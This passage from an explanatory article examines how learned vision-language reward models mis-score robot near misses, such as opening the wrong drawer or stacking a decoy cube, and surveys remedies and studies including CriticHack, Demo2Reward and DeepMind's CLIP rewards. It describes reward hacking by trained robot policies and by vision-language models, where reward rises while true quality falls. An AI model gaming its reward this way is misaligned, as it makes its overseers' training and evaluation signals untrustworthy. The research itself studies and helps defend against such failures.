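Another natural remedy is to score the same recording with the instruction for the wrong drawer and subtract the result. This resembles a log-likelihood ratio between two instructions. Luo and colleagues tried it on 3,584 attempts and obtained these average scores:

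| Instruction given to Robometer | Robot opened the middle drawer | Robot opened only the upper drawer |
|---|---|---|
| "open the middle drawer" | 0.679 | 0.619 |
| "open the top drawer" | 0.747 | 0.602 |
| Difference | −0.068 | +0.017 |

Naming the top drawer in the instruction raised Robometer's score for the robots that had opened the middle one. Subtracting the scores under the two instructions therefore ranked wrong-drawer openings above successes, with an AUROC of 0.19. Subtraction cancels the effect of what the instructions share and leaves the model's response to the changed word. If that response is in the wrong direction, subtraction makes the ranking worse. Similarly, when the instruction named the top drawer, RoboReward-8B gave attempts that opened the middle drawer an average grade of 4.91 and attempts that opened the top one 4.83.

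A small success classifier, trained on 384 labelled attempts, worked much better as the reward. From the second starting policy, it raised success by 15.8 points without increasing wrong-drawer openings. Multiplying its output by Robometer's score made almost no difference. However, the classifier needed success labels for this task.

The most interesting remedy needed no labels. After each attempt, the simulator returned every object that the instruction didn't name to its starting position, rendered the frames again and rescored them with the same Robometer. For attempts that had opened only the upper drawer, the new frames showed an arm moving beside drawers that stayed still. The average score of these attempts fell from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall average of 0.27, while successful attempts kept nearly all of their score.

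Training on these altered frames raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer openings by 1.9 points, about the same as training on the true opening. On the real robot, the resulting policies opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials. In the cube arrangement that had failed earlier, success rose from 19% to 82%, and the decoy never ended up on the block. When the researchers rendered the frames again without moving anything back, wrong-object failures spread as before, so the improvement came from the reset.

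A cruder rule, which gave no reward if an unnamed object moved more than 1 mm, failed on the drawers. The starting policy had nudged another drawer in 85 of its 88 successes, and training on this rule cut the successes to 25.

The reset works only where a simulator can restore objects, and someone has to decide which objects the instruction names. It also targets only one kind of near miss, and would not help when a robot opens the correct drawer only halfway. It hides any damage the robot does to the other objects.

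### From trained reward models to likelihoods

Robometer and RoboReward-8B are trained reward models, so these experiments don't directly test likelihood rewards. The growth rule still applies to likelihood rewards because it holds for any numerical reward. Whether near misses spread depends on how a particular likelihood scores them, which has to be measured.

The earlier sections give reasons to expect similar errors. TOPReward's score kept rising when the robot never approached the object named in the instruction, and image generators often fail to distinguish spatial relations. The restricted experiments in *CriticHack* also included LIV, which scores the similarity between the last frame and the instruction, much as CLIP does. With the blue decoy, all four stacking policies that Luo and colleagues trained on LIV stacked the decoy more often and the target less often. One went from 20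 correct and 21 wrong stacks in 64 attempts to 6 correct and 46 wrong. But LIV didn't reliably increase wrong-object failures with the near-red decoy or on the drawer task, so the outcome depended on the scene even for a single score.

The form of the likelihood also matters. Suppose, for the invented drawer recordings in the first section, that a policy starts with 17% correct openings, 14% wrong ones and 69% standing still. Under the raw log-likelihood, both kinds of opening score below the average, so training would make the policy stand still more often. The log-likelihood ratio, which subtracts the log-likelihood without the instruction, was +12 for correct openings, +10 for wrong ones and −1 for standing still, with an average of about 2.8. Both kinds of opening exceed that average, so a policy trained on the ratio would initially open both drawers more often, as the Robometer-trained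 policies did.

A direct test would train policies on each form from the same starting point and count wrong-object failures without using the reward. It would also need a control trained on the true outcome, because practice at opening drawers might itself increase wrong openings. *CriticHack* relies on such a control to show that the reward was responsible.

### False positives and false negatives

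Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, argued that false positives, such as rewarded near misses, do more harm than false negatives, which are successes that earn no reward. They tested this with artificial rewards in the first three rooms of the game Montezuma's Revenge, where an agent had to follow written instructions to reach an exit. Every agent in the table also received a bonus for exploring. The learning score is higher when the agent earns reward sooner.

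| Reward for following instructions | Learning score | Reached the exit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.550 | 100% |
| Perfect | 0.608 | 100% |
| Small rewards also given near each target | 0.183 | 73.3% |
| Instructions rewarded in any order | 0.051 | 16.7% |

Huang and colleagues treat the reward in the first row as having only false negatives. When rewards were missing, the agent followed the exploration bonus, whereas false rewards led it elsewhere. In the last row, agents kept trying to collect the reward for walking to the exit door, although they had skipped the earlier instruction to fetch the key.

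This comparison somewhat favours the conclusion, because the exploration bonus alone was enough for the agent to reach the exit every time. Without that bonus, removing the perfect reward would have cut the agent's success rate from 100% to zero. The researchers also acknowledge that their tasks may exaggerate the harm from false positives, because real rewards are very rare in them.

They found the same problem with real similarity scores. For the survival game Crafter, they adapted CLIP to the game's graphics, and 98% of the examples it accepted in a validation set were correct. Agents trained with its rewards still scored only 9.4 to 10.8, while agents trained without them scored 16.8. Part of that loss came from the fixed list of instructions, which didn't cover zombie attacks. Errors in the adapted model could plausibly explain the rest despite its validation result, because the validation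 examples came largely from expert play and an agent in training goes to many places that experts avoid.

Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, give an example in which both kinds of error occurred together. They used Qwen3-VL-8B, without training it as a reward model, to classify whether a simulated robot had put a nut on a peg. The model answered with a single character, 1 for complete or 0 for incomplete. Always taking the more probable character is equivalent to thresholding an answer-token probability. The reward rose steadily during policy training, but the robot never completed the task.

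The judge's record on demonstrations helps to explain this. It accepted 5.3% of the clips in which the nut was not yet on the peg, which are false positives, and 0.6% of those in which it was. Incomplete clips were therefore about nine times as likely to earn a reward as complete ones. By the growth rule, a policy whose attempts had similar scores would learn to avoid finishing. The number of false positives matters less than how their reward compares with the reward for success.

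Their remedy, Demo2Reward, keeps the judge frozen and has another model rewrite its instruction. The rewriting uses a few demonstrations in which a person has marked the completed frames, and it weights avoiding false positives 100 times as heavily as recognising successes. With the rewritten instruction, the judge accepted 14.9% of the complete clips on the nut task and none of the incomplete ones. On a can-moving task, the false-positive rate fell from 26.1% to zero, but the share of successes accepted also fell, from 100% to 68.8%. Policies trained with the rewritten instructions generally did better in simulation. On a real robot that had to put a lid on a pot, the success rate was about 20 percentage points higher than with the original instruction and close to the rate with a hand-written success test.

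The rewritten instructions don't always describe the task better. One calls a blue stick red, apparently because that wording suited the judge's errors. Another was meant to reward closing a box but describes only a box that has left the table and has a green dot visible on top. Gumbsch and colleagues found that several different rewrites led to similar success rates, so the odd wording did no obvious harm in their tests. But a policy that lifted an open box might satisfy the second instruction, and three successful demonstrations wouldn't reveal that flaw.

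### Why some experiments find no reward hacking

Baumli, Baveja and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a much more encouraging result in *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards* (2023). They trained agents to find, lift and place objects in a simulated house and to open apps on a simulated phone. The reward came from CLIP-type models with no training on those environments. As the agents collected more of this reward, their true success also rose, and the researchers saw no reward hacking "within the training budget".

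Baumli and colleagues defined reward hacking as a fall in true reward while the model's reward keeps rising. The drawer policies in *CriticHack* would not count as reward hacking under this definition, because their success rate rose. Baumli and colleagues saw a persistent gap between the two rewards, but their success curves don't separate near misses from other failures. Their result rules out a collapse in performance during the experiment, but not an increase in wrong-object behaviour.

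The design of the reward may also have helped. They compared the image with the requested goal and with other goals that the agent could achieve, then gave a reward of 1 only if the requested goal's share was above a threshold:

share = exp(similarity to the goal / temperature) / sum over all listed goals of exp(similarity / temperature)

An agent that picks up the wrong object should match another goal on the list more closely, which lowers its own score. This method also contrasts instructions, as did the one that failed for Robometer. It probably worked better here because many household objects and app screens look distinct and CLIP is good at recognising objects, whereas the drawers differed only in position. Larger models, up to 1.4 billion parameters, recognised success more accurately and produced better agents.

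The growth rule reconciles these results. If near misses are rare at the start or score no better than a fumble, success can rise without a rise in near misses, as in the swapped cube arrangement and perhaps in the DeepMind experiments. If near misses score well above a fumble but no higher than success, both near misses and successes become more common for a while. If unfinished or wrong behaviour scores above success, as on the nut task, reward can rise with no success at all. The length of training also matters. In the example with a reward of 0.9 for the wrong drawer, the success rate rises at first and later falls.

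In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a measure that can help distinguish these cases. They take the examples where training increased the reward and calculate the share of new answers that a stronger model judges to be reward hacking. If that share is higher than the share among all answers, the reward gains are concentrated on bad behaviour. They applied the measure to vision-language models with simple scoring rules, not likelihoods. With a reward that mainly checked the form of the answer, a 2-billion-parameter model's reward rose while its judged quality fell, and 42.6% of its answers counted as hacking. With a 32-billion-parameter model, that figure fell to 18.3%, but more than half of the model's answers were still worse than before training.

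For a robot, the equivalent would be to count how many of the attempts whose likelihood reward improved now open the wrong drawer. The count has to come from the simulator, a person or some other source that doesn't share the reward model's errors.
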